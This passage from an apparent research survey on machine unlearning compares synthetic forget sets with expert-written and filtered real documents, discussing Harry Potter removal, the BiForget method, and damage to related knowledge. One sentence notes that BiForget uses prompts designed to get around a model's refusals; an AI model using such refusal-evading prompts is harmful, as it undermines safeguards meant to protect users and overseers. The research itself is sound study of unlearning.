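| Filtered from pretraining corpora | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Facts listed from a keyword | 8.7 | 14.1 |

The experts' set beat the textbook in 9 of the 12 combinations of subject, model and method, though often by a small margin. The textbook beat the filtered documents in 10 of the 12. Real documents on a subject can therefore make a worse forget set than invented text. This result may not extend to documents chosen by attribution, because the filter selected documents by subject without measuring their influence on the models.

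Zhu and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels. The synthetic textbook consistently worked better than excerpts from the books, as measured by multiple-choice questions about the novels and tests of general ability. It also worked better than a simpler synthetic version that skipped the intermediate steps, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the textbook's greater variety. The textbook may also have worked better than the excerpts because it states facts about the story more directly than scenes and dialogue do. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, models learned facts better from retellings than from the original documents, and similar text may also be better for removing facts. The multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can still recite the novels, which may matter more to a copyright holder.

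A separate generator may write about things the target model does not know, which risks the damage that Kim and colleagues found. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, therefore have the target model write its own forget set. Their system, BiForget, prompts the model to list topics within a subject and then write about each one. It also uses prompts designed to get around the model's refusals, and looks for answers that the model gives unusually high probabilities. To build a set for removing a single statement, it prompts the model to reword that statement. For Harry Potter, the set was half the size of earlier ones but more varied.

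Xu and colleagues distinguish a "real" forget set of matching examples in the training data from an "ideal" one that also includes paraphrases and logical consequences. Even the ideal set for the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland would omit the news item about ministers returning to Warsaw, because the item neither states the fact nor follows from it. Unlearning that directly suppresses the fact may work without that item, but a model retrained without the ideal set could still learn the fact from such items.

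A synthetic forget set has no link to the documents that taught the model, so a developer who uses one cannot tell a publisher that the influence of a particular article has gone. The retraining standard also gives no useful target if the synthetic sentences were never in the training data, because a model retrained without them is the original model. For a meaningful comparison, the developer would have to find the real documents on the subject and retrain without them.

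A forget set that covers a whole subject can also damage neighbouring knowledge. One of Zhu and colleagues' models answered 72.9% of college biology questions correctly before unlearning biosecurity with the synthetic textbook, and 66.0%, 56.7% or 39.8% afterwards, depending on the unlearning method. The experts' forget set also lowered accuracy, to between 46.3% and 69.7%, so synthetic text is not the only cause. A single fact is even harder to separate from related knowledge. A textbook on Poland's capital would naturally cover Warsaw's history, population and government, and using all of it as a forget set could remove much of what the model knows about the city.
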